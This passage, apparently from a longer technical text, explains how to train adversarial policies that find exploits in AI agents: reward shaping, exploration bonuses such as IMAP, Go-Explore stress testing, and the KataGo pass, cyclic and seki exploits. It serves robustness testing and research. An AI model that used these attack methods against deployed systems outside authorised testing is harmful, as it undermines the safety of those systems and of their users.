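The drawback is that the tester needs a winning line to start from. It might come from a human player, another attacker, or a game that an earlier version of the victim lost. If the victim always replies the same way, one complete winning line already proves that $V^* = 1$, and training adds little. The method is more useful when the victim's replies vary, because the attacker has to learn a policy that works against all of them. It is also more useful when the tester has only a promising position and does not know how to reach it.

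To defend KataGo against the cyclic attack, its developers started about 0.08% of its practice games with the attack already under way, so that the network would meet positions it rarely reached on its own. An attacker could use the same positions to practise finishing the attack. The tester would then need to check that the attacker can also reach them from an empty board, because a win from a chosen position doesn't count towards $V(\hat\pi)$.

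### Intermediate rewards that preserve the best response

*Reward shaping* adds rewards during the game so that the attacker gets credit for progress before it wins. The danger is that the attacker may learn to collect the added rewards instead of winning. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of shaping avoids this. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is a guess at how promising it is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

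$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the attacker values each later reward less than the one before.

The proof adds up the rewards of a whole game. Let the game run through situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ with ordinary rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{T-1}$. The total with shaping is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

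Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential of every finished game to zero, the last one vanishes too, and the shaped total is the ordinary total minus $\Phi(s_0)$. Since the attacker's actions do not affect $\Phi(s_0)$, all policies keep their order and the best response stays the same.

In the toy game, let $\Phi = 0.1k$ after $k$ moves if all of them were correct, and zero after any mistake, with $\gamma = 1$. Each of the first seven correct moves earns 0.1. The eighth ends the game, so the attacker loses the accumulated 0.7 and receives 1 for the win, for a total of 1. An attacker that plays three correct moves and then a wrong one earns 0.3, then loses it and ends with zero.

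This cancellation also limits what shaping can do for an attacker that never wins. In the simplest policy-gradient method, every move gets credit for the whole game's result. All lost games still have a shaped total of zero, so the update is as empty as before. Shaping helps methods that judge a move by its immediate reward and the estimated value of the next situation. For those, the signal is

$$r + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + V(s') - V(s),$$

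where $V$ now stands for the value network's estimate. If $V$ starts near zero, a correct move in the toy game gets a signal of 0.1 straight away. But an attacker that keeps losing will eventually give back all the potential it has collected, so the value network learns $V(s) = -\Phi(s)$. The four terms then cancel and the signal disappears. The attacker has to turn the early guidance into real wins before that happens.

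The potential also has to be a good guess. The one used here reveals the winning sequence, which a real tester doesn't know. By the theorem, a bad guess leaves the best response unchanged, but it can still slow training.

### Bonuses that mislead

Other kinds of bonus carry no such guarantee. Suppose one of the four options in the toy game captures a piece, and the designer pays 0.2 for each capture because captures look like progress. Suppose also that the winning sequence contains two captures, while capturing on all eight moves loses. The totals are

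$$\text{winning sequence: } 1 + 2(0.2) = 1.4, \qquad \text{eight captures: } 8(0.2) = 1.6.$$

An attacker that maximises its reward now loses every game. Its win rate of zero would look like a failure to learn, although it has learned what the designer rewarded. Any bonus above $1/6$ per capture has this effect. Exploration bonuses, which reward the attacker for reaching new situations, can cause the same problem if they stay large.

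One remedy is to use the bonus only at first. Bansal and colleagues took this approach in 2017 when they trained simulated bodies to compete in games such as wrestling. The bodies had to learn to stand and move before they could win, so training began with frequent rewards for basic movement and gradually replaced them with the reward for winning. If $\beta$ is the weight of the temporary reward, the attacker maximises

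$$\beta\, r_{\text{dense}} + (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{win}},$$

and the designer lowers $\beta$ to zero during training.

Annealing, the gradual removal of the temporary reward, ends with the correct objective. In the toy game, the winning sequence becomes the better choice once $\beta$ falls below about 0.45, but by then the attacker may capture on nearly every move. If it captures 97% of the time and chooses each of the other options 1% of the time, it plays the winning sequence about once in a trillion games, far less often than an untrained attacker. Annealing works well when the temporary reward teaches something that winning requires, such as standing in wrestling, but it cannot undo a habit that keeps the attacker away from the winning sequence.

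### Rewards from the victim's own estimates

The victim often has a value network of its own. If that network's estimate of the victim's position falls, the attacker may be making progress. Bairamian and colleagues built this idea into an attacker called the Minimax Exploiter. Its reward for each move before the end of the game is

$$r_t - \alpha\gamma\, V_{\text{victim}}(s_{t+1}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the victim's estimate. They also shift the extra term so that it is never positive, which prevents the attacker from prolonging a game to collect rewards.

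The Minimax Exploiter learned faster than an attacker that used the same learning method but was rewarded only for winning or losing. This held in noughts and crosses, Connect 4, a boxing game and *For Honor*, a commercial fighting game. In Connect 4, the victim's estimates were poor because it looked only three moves ahead. An attacker that learned from those estimates and ignored later rewards failed, ending with an average score of about −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Minimax Exploiter gave the same estimates a weight of 0.01 and still learned faster than the attacker rewarded only for winning or losing.

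Hand-designed bonuses gave mixed results. In the boxing game, a reward for every punch that landed worked better than one based on the victim's estimates. Bairamian and colleagues explain that being hit does a boxer little harm in this game, so aggressive play works well. In *For Honor*, they trained main agents and exploiters in turn, with each exploiter starting from random weights and aiming for an 85% win rate against a frozen main agent. In 24 hours, the Minimax Exploiter reached that target 11 times in each of three runs. Exploiters with a bonus for landing hits or a penalty for taking them reached it nine times in their best runs.

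These experiments measure speed more than the ability to rescue a failed attack. In a run of over 100 hours, the ordinary exploiter reached the target 13 times, compared with 16 for the Minimax Exploiter, so it could clearly find wins without help. The counts also don't compare attacks on the same victims, because each type of exploiter faced a different series of main agents, which had trained against that exploiter's earlier versions.

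Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may change which policy is best. The shaping theorem makes the reason clear. With the potential $\Phi = -\alpha V_{\text{victim}}$, the safe reward would be

$$-\alpha\gamma\, V_{\text{victim}}(s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, V_{\text{victim}}(s_t).$$

The Minimax Exploiter uses only the first term, so it rewards the attacker for every move on which the victim's estimate of its own prospects is low. The safe version rewards the attacker only when that estimate changes.

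The difference matters most for the exploits that are hardest to find, because a victim often loses where its estimates are wrong. In games against the cyclic-adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring of stones, often until the move before. Suppose a victim values its position at 1 throughout a game that it will lose, and at 0 throughout an even game that it will win. Ignoring discounting, the attacker's total reward over $n$ moves is about $1 - \alpha n$ for the exploit and $-1$ for the even game, so the exploit becomes the worse choice once $\alpha n$ exceeds 2. That happens after 200 moves if $\alpha = 0.01$, and after 20 if $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight Bairamian and colleagues used in noughts and crosses.

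The safe version would keep the exploit as the best choice, but it would do little to help the attacker find it. KataGo's estimate barely changes while the ring is forming, so almost all of the extra reward would arrive just before the capture, when the attacker is about to win anyway.

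## What if the weakness lies in positions the attacker never reaches?

An attacker that wins some of its training games can learn from them, but only about the positions in those games, and the victim's worst mistakes may lie elsewhere. In the toy game, an untrained attacker that plays 10,000 games wins about 190 of them with the opening that works 30% of the time. It still has a 54% chance of never reaching the position one move short of the certain win, because reaching it takes seven correct moves in a row, which happens on average once in $4^7 = 16{,}384$ games.

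Learning can make this worse. Suppose the attacker learns to play the first move of the 30% opening in 97% of its games and each other first move in 1%, and still plays at random after that. It now reaches the position before the certain win once in 409,600 games. It wins more often than before, but encounters the victim's real weakness 25 times less often.

### Why random moves rarely lead far

Most attackers explore by adding randomness to single moves. In the $\epsilon$-greedy method, an agent usually plays the move it rates best and plays a random one with probability $\epsilon$. Agents that control simulated robots usually add random noise to each movement. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) say in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that such methods work when almost every action brings a reward, but hardly ever when rewards are sparse.

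Each random choice is independent of the last, so if a robot steps left or right at random, most of the steps cancel. After 100 steps, it is typically only about 10 steps from where it started. The chance that its next 20 steps all go left is about one in a million.

An attacker that plays a random move 10% of the time, with four options each time, has a 2.5% chance of playing a particular move it doesn't favour. It will play five such moves in a row about once in 100 million attempts. More randomness would make the five moves likelier, but it would also disrupt the good play needed to reach the position where they matter. In Go, for example, an attacker may have to keep its stones alive for a hundred moves before it can exploit a mistake.

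### What missing positions do to the gradient

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed how unreached positions limit training. Their basic setting favours the attacker. The attacker faces finitely many situations and stores a separate probability for every move in each, so it can represent any strategy. It is also trained with the exact gradient instead of an estimate from games, which removes sampling noise.

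Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that an attacker with policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be its average result if it plays move $a$ there and then follows $\pi$. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d^\pi(s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

A situation that the attacker never visits has $d^\pi(s) = 0$ and adds nothing to the gradient, however badly the victim would play there.

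The attacker's shortfall depends on different weights. Write $\pi^*$ for the best response, $d^*(s)$ for the share of time it spends in $s$, and $A^\pi(s,a)$ for how much better move $a$ is than the attacker's usual play in $s$. Then

$$V^* - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s) \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a).$$

The shortfall counts each situation by how often the *best response* reaches it, while the gradient counts it by how often the *attacker* does. Multiplying and dividing by $d^\pi(s)$, then taking out the largest ratio, gives the gradient-domination bound:

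$$V^* - V(\pi) \le \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d^\pi(s)} \cdot G(\pi), \qquad G(\pi) = \max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi - \pi)^\top \nabla V(\pi).$$

$G(\pi)$ is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts from moving towards any other policy. If the ratio is modest, an attacker whose gradient has almost vanished must be close to a best response. But if the attacker never visits a situation that the best response reaches, the ratio is infinite, and even a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the attacker is close to a best response. In the toy game, ignoring discounting, the ratio is 16,384 for the untrained attacker and 409,600 for the one that has learned the 30% opening.

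The tester can improve coverage by choosing where training games start. If a share $\mu(s)$ of them start in situation $s$, the bound becomes

$$V^* - V(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)} \cdot G_\mu(\pi),$$

where $G_\mu$ uses the gradient for games with those starts. The maximum is called the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. When every game starts from an empty board, it is infinite. In the toy game, starting equally often from each of the eight positions on the winning line brings it down to 1. A tester who doesn't know the winning line could start equally often from all 21,845 positions in which the attacker has a move to make, which gives about 2,700. Varied starting positions therefore help even when nobody knows which of them matter.

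Agarwal and colleagues prove that a simple form of gradient training gets as close to the best response as desired if the coefficient is finite. The number of updates they guarantee this within grows with the number of situations and the square of the coefficient, so the guarantee is useless for a game as large as Go. For softmax policies, the kind that networks usually use, they prove that training eventually converges to the best response if the starting positions cover every situation. They don't prove how quickly this happens, and they suspect that it can be exponentially slow.

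Natural policy gradient, another method in the paper, needs a number of updates that doesn't depend on the coefficient, but only because the exact update already includes the value of every move in every reachable situation. A real attacker has to visit a situation to learn those values, so it still faces the problem.

### A chain with almost no gradient

The paper also gives an example in which the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. The agent has to move along a chain of $H + 2$ situations. Only one of four actions leads forward, and only the far end pays a reward. Suppose the agent gives every action some probability, but chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time. For long enough chains,

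$$\lVert \nabla V \rVert \le \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4}, \qquad V^* - V(\pi) \ge \frac{H+1}{8} - \frac{(H+1)^2}{3^H}.$$

Under the proof's conditions, "long enough" means roughly 560 steps or more. At $H = 600$, the gradient is below $10^{-71}$, although the agent scores at least 75 points below the best possible score on a scale from 0 to 601. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so using the curvature of $V$ as well doesn't help. These figures are for exact gradients, and an agent that estimated them from sampled attempts would almost certainly get zero.

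The example shows a limit of methods that follow the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues point out that other algorithms solve the chain in a reasonable number of steps. Those algorithms record what they have tried in each situation and seek out what they haven't. Go has too many positions for such a record, but an exploration bonus can approximate it.

### Four bonuses for an attacker

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, built an attacker around such bonuses and called it IMAP, for Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy. It cannot see the victim's network, value estimates or training rewards. In two-player games it controls the opponent. In single-agent tasks it makes small changes, up to a fixed size, to what the victim observes. It maximises

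$$J_{\text{IMAP}}(\pi) = J_{\text{attack}}(\pi) + \tau_k\, J_{\text{bonus}}(\pi),$$

where $J_{\text{attack}}$ is minus the victim's average success and $\tau_k$ is the weight of the bonus at update $k$. Write $d(s)$ for how often the current attacker's games visit state $s$. The four bonuses are:

- **State coverage**, which is highest when the latest games spread evenly over the states: $-\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s)$.
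- **Policy coverage**, which applies the same formula to all games so far. With $\rho(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i(s)$, the sum over every earlier version of the attacker, it is $-\sum_s \rho(s)\ln\rho(s)$.
- **Risk**, which rewards the attacker for keeping the victim near a chosen state $s_0$: $-\sum_s d(s)\,\lVert s_{\text{victim}} - s_0\rVert$. Zheng and colleagues use the victim's starting state.
- **Divergence**, which rewards the attacker for acting differently from its past selves: $\sum_s d(s)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{mimic}})$. Here $\pi_{\text{mimic}}$ is a second network trained to imitate the earlier versions, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of move probabilities are.

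The two coverage bonuses can reward different behavior. Suppose nine of the attacker's first ten batches went to one of two regions. State coverage is highest if the next batch is split evenly between the regions, while policy coverage is highest if the whole batch goes to the less-visited one.

Robot states are continuous, so the attacker almost never visits the same state twice and cannot count visits. IMAP instead estimates the density of recorded states around a state $s$ from the distance to its $K$th nearest neighbour among them, taking $d(s) \approx 1/\text{distance}$. The reward for visiting a state is the derivative of the bonus. For state coverage, this is $-\ln d(s) - 1$, or roughly $\ln(\text{distance}) - 1$, so the attacker gets a larger reward for visiting isolated states.

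In two-player games, the coverage bonuses have one part for the attacker's own states, with weight $1 - \xi$, and one for the victim's, with weight $\xi$.

### Keeping the bonus from taking over

None of these bonuses has the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so an attacker may end up collecting them instead of beating the victim. Zheng and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that an update not lower the attack's own result. They turn the requirement into an adjustable weight:

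$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_k}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\,\big[J_{\text{attack}}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_{\text{attack}}(\pi_k)\big],$$

with $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\lambda$ never allowed below zero. When the attack gets worse, $\lambda$ rises and the bonus counts for less.

The paper describes $\lambda$ as growing over the course of training, so that the attacker explores first and exploits later. The update rule doesn't do this by itself. Added up over many updates, it gives

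$$\lambda_k = \eta\,\big[\text{best result so far} - \text{current result}\big].$$

With $\eta = 10$, if the attacker's success rate falls from 80% to 70%, then $\lambda = 1$, which halves the bonus. The bonus returns to full weight once the success rate is back at 80%. The correction protects what the attacker has already achieved, but it may also cut exploration short when the attacker has to play worse for a while to find a better strategy.

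### How much the bonuses helped

The first experiments compared IMAP with SA-RL, an earlier attack that explores only through random noise, on four simulated walking and running tasks. Most of the 22 victims had been trained with some defence against attack. Both attacks could change the victim's observations up to the same limit and used the same simple reward. The best of the four IMAP attackers did more damage than SA-RL to 15 of the 22 victims.

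The hardest-looking victims came from WocaR, a defence that estimates an agent's worst-case reward during training and improves it. Zheng and colleagues report that IMAP cut the performance of these agents by 34% to 54%. The abstract speaks of four tasks, but the results include WocaR agents in only three:

| Victim's average reward | No attack | SA-RL | IMAP, policy coverage | IMAP, best of four |
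|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 1,850 | 1,646 | 1,646 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,871 | 2,874 | 2,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 | 4,026 | 3,734 |

SA-RL, which lacks the bonuses, had already cut the same agents' rewards by 49%, 31% and 29%. The paper's illustration of SA-RL failing to slow the WocaR walker cannot be typical of the 300 test episodes. The bonuses exposed somewhat more of a weakness that SA-RL had largely found.

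The best-of-four figures give IMAP four chances against SA-RL's one. The Walker difference of 131 points could also be chance, since the standard error over 300 episodes is about 95. Comparing SA-RL with policy coverage alone is fairer. Policy coverage beat SA-RL on two of the three WocaR agents and tied on the third. Averaged over all victims, it did better in all four tasks, though only slightly in two.

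The bonuses made a larger difference in nine tasks where the victim is judged only on whether it reaches a goal. A score near 1 means that the victim nearly always succeeded, so the attacker wants a low one. Four of the tasks and the overall average show the range:

| Victim's score | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Best bonus with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
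| Sparse Walker | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Sparse HalfCheetah | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Ant in four rooms | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Sparse Walker is a clear case of a missed weakness. SA-RL barely affected the victim after 5 million training steps, and a tester might have called the victim robust. With the risk bonus, the attacker made it fail almost every time after half a million steps. The same bonus ruined the attack on HalfCheetah and in the U-shaped maze, where the victim did about as well as with no attack. The maze result is surprising because keeping a victim near its starting point should also stop it from reaching a goal. A tester could not easily have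 predicted which bonus would work.

The correction fixed some of these attacks. In the four-room task, it lowered the victim's score under the risk attack from 0.74 to 0.22. But in Sparse Walker it undid most of the gain, raising the victim's score from −0.04 to 0.80. If the tester picks the best of the four bonuses for each task, the average score is 0.11 without the correction and 0.21 with it. Most of that difference comes from Sparse Walker, and results with and without the correction are about equal on the other eight tasks. The correction is worth trying when a bonus seems to distract the attacker, but these results don't support using it every time.

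### The result in YouShallNotPass

In *YouShallNotPass*, a simulated humanoid runs for a finish line and another tries to block it. The runner is the victim and loses if it doesn't cross the line within 500 time steps. The blocker won 59.64% of games with the attack method that Gleave and colleagues published in 2020, and 83.91% with the policy-coverage bonus and the correction. In a penalty shoot-out game called *KickAndDefend*, the attacker's win rate rose from 47.02% to 56.96%.

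Both blockers faced the same kind of victim under the same rules, so the older attack fell at least 24 percentage points short of $V^*$ even though it won most of its games. Its blocker collapsed on the ground, whereas the new one learned to intercept the runner. Zheng and colleagues mention a stronger alternative to the older method, an attack with a published rate of 76% that had access to the victim's value estimates.

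Another test varied $\xi$, the share of the bonus that depends on the victim's states. The attack worked well with $\xi$ at 0.5 or 1 but fell back to about 60% at zero, when the bonus rewarded the blocker only for reaching new states of its own. The paper presents this as evidence that the attacker's own states are critical, but its formula implies the opposite. Putting the *victim* into unfamiliar situations helped, which makes sense when the aim is to find the victim's mistakes.

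### Searching for rare accidents

Engineers face the same coverage problem when they look for rare failures in a simulated vehicle or aircraft. In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement learning agent controls disturbances in the simulation, such as sensor noise and the behaviour of other people, and tries to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using this method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close.

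The goal differs slightly from a best response. Almost any system fails under sufficiently bizarre disturbances, so the tester wants the *most probable* sequence that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E,$$

where $E$ is the set of failures. Each disturbance $a$ costs the agent $-\log P(a \mid s)$, and a run that ends without a failure brings a very large penalty. The costs add up to minus the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the cheapest failure is also the likeliest.

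This reward makes exploration harder. Every run without a failure gets the same large penalty, and the penalty on each step pushes the agent towards ordinary disturbances, which a good system survives. Testers often add a hand-made hint, such as a smaller penalty when the car passes closer to a pedestrian. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, and found them more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) examines what happens when no such hint is available.

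### Returning before exploring

Their method adapts Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) developed for video games in which rewards are extremely rare. The program keeps an archive of states it has reached, picks one, goes back to it without any random moves, and explores from there. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard test of exploration, it scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

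A chain of 100 steps shows why returning helps. Suppose the program picks an archived state at random and tries one random action from it. When the archive holds $j$ states, it picks the furthest one $1/j$ of the time and then moves forward a quarter of the time, so a new state takes $4j$ tries on average. The whole chain takes

$$4(1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 20{,}200$$

tries, and random play from the start would essentially never finish it. Go-Explore does much less for the toy game, where every sequence of moves leads to a different position and the archive would have to hold nearly all of them. It needs many routes to lead to the same few states, or a good rule for treating similar states as one.

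Koren and Kochenderfer did not give their program access to the simulator's internal state. It grouped situations by the time step and the approximate disturbance just applied, and returned to a situation by replaying its whole history. It more often chose situations that had led to good results or that it had rarely tried. This grouping is a crude measure of coverage, because two runs with the car and pedestrian in quite different places can count as the same situation.

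Their test had a car approaching a crossing at 25 miles an hour while a pedestrian stepped out. The agent controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Each method had 100 rounds of training with a batch size of 500:

| Scenario | Distance hint | Steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
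| Easy | Yes | 50 | Likeliest failure | Failure found | Least likely failure |
| Medium | No | 50 | None found | Likelier failure | Failure found |
| Hard | No | 100 | None found | None found | Failure found |

In the hard scenario, two of the three methods found no crashes, although the car could crash. The hard and medium scenarios both last five simulated seconds and start from the same positions, but in the hard one the time step is halved, so the agent acts twice as often. This lengthens the search. It also makes random accelerations cancel out more, so the typical change in speed they produce is about 29% smaller, which may partly explain why tree search stopped finding crashes.

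Go-Explore performed worst of the methods when the distance hint was available, so it can't generally replace ordinary training. Koren and Kochenderfer combined the two. They took each failure they found and trained a network starting from its last step, then from progressively earlier steps. This made every failure more likely, though it used batches ten times as large.

The evidence is limited to one crossing, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The medium scenario moved the pedestrian's starting point as well as removing the distance hint, so the missing hint may not be the whole reason deep reinforcement learning failed there. That method also lacked the reward for randomness that many attackers use.

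### When a bonus doesn't improve coverage

An exploration bonus can also fail to get an agent to new places. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four bonuses in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent has to find a goal or open doors in the right order. The tasks had no victim, but the agents faced the same problem of rare rewards. The agents trained for 40 million steps, with five runs for each method, and saw their surroundings either as a compact code or as an image.

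One bonus gave the agent a reward of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for reaching a state it had now visited $N(s)$ times. With the compact code, this method covered the grid quickly and learned fastest in every task. With images, the program had to group similar pictures before counting them, and the method did poorly in most tasks. The grouping picked up irrelevant details and missed important ones, so the bonus no longer tracked which states were new. A plain reward for random actions, which doesn't depend on recognising states, did slightly better.

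Another method, DIAYN, rewards an agent for learning behaviours that an observer could distinguish by the states they visit. With images, it covered few states and did worse than training without any bonus. The agent can earn this reward by going to a few easily recognised corners and staying there. With the compact code, DIAYN often had the highest coverage of all the methods but still did badly at the tasks. This may be partly because it spent 25 million of its 40 million steps practising without the task's own reward. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the number of states visited as proof of a thorough attack.

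Kayal and colleagues tested only one bonus of each type, and only in small grid worlds. The difficulty with counting would be worse in Go, where almost every position after the opening is new, so the count bonus would be the same nearly everywhere and wouldn't guide the attacker. A useful bonus would have to group positions that the victim handles in the same way, and a tester who doesn't yet know the victim's weakness can only guess which positions those are.

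## Why does an attacker settle on one exploit and miss a larger one?

An attacker can win many of its training games and still end far below the best response, because it learns from the wins it gets, and easy wins come first. In the toy game, an opening of two correct moves wins 30% of the time, while a sequence of eight correct moves always wins. An untrained attacker wins with the opening about once in 53 games and with the eight-move sequence once in 65,536.

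The difference already shows at the first move. Let $Q$ be the attacker's average result after a given first move if it plays at random from then on:

$$Q(\text{opening}) = \tfrac14 \times 0.3 = 0.075, \qquad Q(\text{certain win}) = \left(\tfrac14\right)^7 \approx 0.00006.$$

The first move of the weaker exploit looks about 1,200 times as good as the first move of the certain win. A policy-gradient update makes a move less likely if its result is below average, and the average over all four first moves is 0.019. The first move of the certain win is below that average, so it loses probability from the start, at almost the same rate as the two first moves that always lose.

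### Why one lucky win doesn't help

The attacker from the earlier example plays the first move of the opening in 97% of its games and each other first move in 1%. It has also learned the second move of the opening, so it wins about 290 games in every 1,000. It plays the certain win by chance only once in 1.6 million games.

Even when that happens, the attacker learns the wrong lesson. Its expected result $b$ is about 0.29, so a win has an advantage of 0.71 whichever way it came about. Nothing in a single game shows that one line wins every time and the other only 30% of the time. In a batch of 1,000 games, about ten begin with the first move of the certain win. If one of them wins and nine lose, their advantages add up to

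$$0.71 - 9 \times 0.29 = -1.9,$$

and the update makes that first move less likely, in the same batch in which it led to a perfect win.

The move gains probability only once its average result exceeds 0.29, which requires the attacker to get each of the other seven moves right about 84% of the time. It gets each one right only 25% of the time and hardly ever practises them. The opening is a *local exploit*, meaning that small changes of strategy can't improve on it, although a better exploit exists. The language-model attackers that Yin and colleagues trained in 2026 similarly fixated on their few early successes.

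### The first exploit found in KataGo

The attacks on KataGo also found the easy exploit first. Wang and colleagues tested simple scripts against networks without search. One script, which played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win, won every game against the first network in the pass-adversary's curriculum. Another, which played random moves around the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against the latest network. An untrained attacker was therefore close to a winning strategy. Training the pass-adversary to win 99.9% of games took the equivalent of 20 days' work by one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

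The pass-adversary claims one corner and leaves a few stones scattered through the rest of the board. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, the stones stay on the board, so KataGo gets no points for the territory around them. If KataGo passes before capturing them, the attacker passes too and wins. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, it always put its chance of winning above 99.5%.

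A small amount of search defeats the trick. Even though the attacker modelled KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 87.8% when KataGo used 8 visits a move to 8% at 16 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI's website showing the research team's games, also puts the limit at around 8 visits. Search probably works so well here because the losing line is short. One pass from each side ends the game, so even a small search can reach the final score and use it instead of the network's mistaken estimate.

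### Two more exploits

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only if it had no legal moves outside territory that the opponent could never capture. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. It still won 456 of 1,000 games against the unmodified version when neither used search. The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 of its evaluation games against the defended network.

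A second attack started from a new random network and used a longer curriculum that later added search. It produced the cyclic-adversary, which won 95.7% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, about 109 times as much compute as the first attack. The cyclic-adversary also beat KataGo without the defence, so the weakness was there before the defence was added.

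The run that started from an early KataGo checkpoint found a third exploit, the seki standoff. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Black is 8.5 points ahead and needs only to pass. The ordinary KataGo passes, but the defended one plays into the seki, loses the stones there, and ends 25.5 points behind.

| | Pass exploit | Cyclic exploit | Seki exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's starting weights | Random | Random | Early KataGo checkpoint |
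| Victim at the end of training | Undefended, no search | Defended, up to 131,072 visits | Defended |
| Works on the undefended victim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Works on the defended victim | No | Yes | Yes |

### What the first exploit suggested about search

A tester who stopped after finding the pass-adversary could reasonably have concluded that the weakness was in the network playing without search, and that KataGo was safe at any setting strong enough to beat the best humans. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits a move, and the pass-adversary stopped working at far fewer visits. Giving the attacker more search did not help it against KataGo at 8 visits.

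The cyclic-adversary usually beat KataGo even when KataGo searched heavily. It won 72% of 25 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search with a billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

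The two exploits differ in how far ahead KataGo has to look. The decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture of the ring in 25 games that KataGo lost with less search, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 games that KataGo lost at 10 million visits. The pass-adversary result correctly measured one short trick, but it provided little evidence about how search affects exploits with a longer delay.

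The pass-adversary won 99.9% of its games against the victim it trained on, so a larger exploit could have added at most 0.1 percentage points. The cyclic exploit was larger only against victims that used search, and the pass-adversary never trained against one. A tester interested in KataGo with search would have had to train the attacker against a victim that used it. The second attack blocked the trick and added search, so comparing the two attacks doesn't show how much each change contributed.

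### One run, several exploits

The cyclic-adversary used a different exploit before it came to rely on the ring. An expert on the team reviewed five games against each of four victims at regular points in training. The early attacker had no consistent strategy. By about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group that was nearly surrounded, then capturing the group before KataGo responded to the threat. This worked consistently against the latest defended network without search, but won almost no games against the same network at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the attacker mostly used the ring. Near the end of its 545 million steps, it began setting traps that took more moves to end in a capture, and these beat victims that used much more search.

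The curriculum may explain why this attacker kept switching exploits. At each new stage, any exploit that the stronger victim could handle no longer earned the attacker reward. This resembles blocking the exploit by hand, except that the tester doesn't need to understand how it works. However, the sample is small, and no control run kept the victim fixed.

### The same pattern in simulated robots

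*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes one exploit replacing another in the blocking game *You Shall Not Pass*. A normal opponent, trained by self-play, stopped the runner in 47% of games. The attacker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The attacker fell into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the exploit worked through what the runner saw.

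Further training the runner against this attacker cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%. A new attacker, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first had by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. It also beat the original runner so, as with KataGo, blocking one exploit exposed another that already worked on the original victim.

### What restarts can find

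The cheapest remedy is to train again with a different random seed. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of finding the larger exploit, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs finds it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Chance per run | 5 runs | 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
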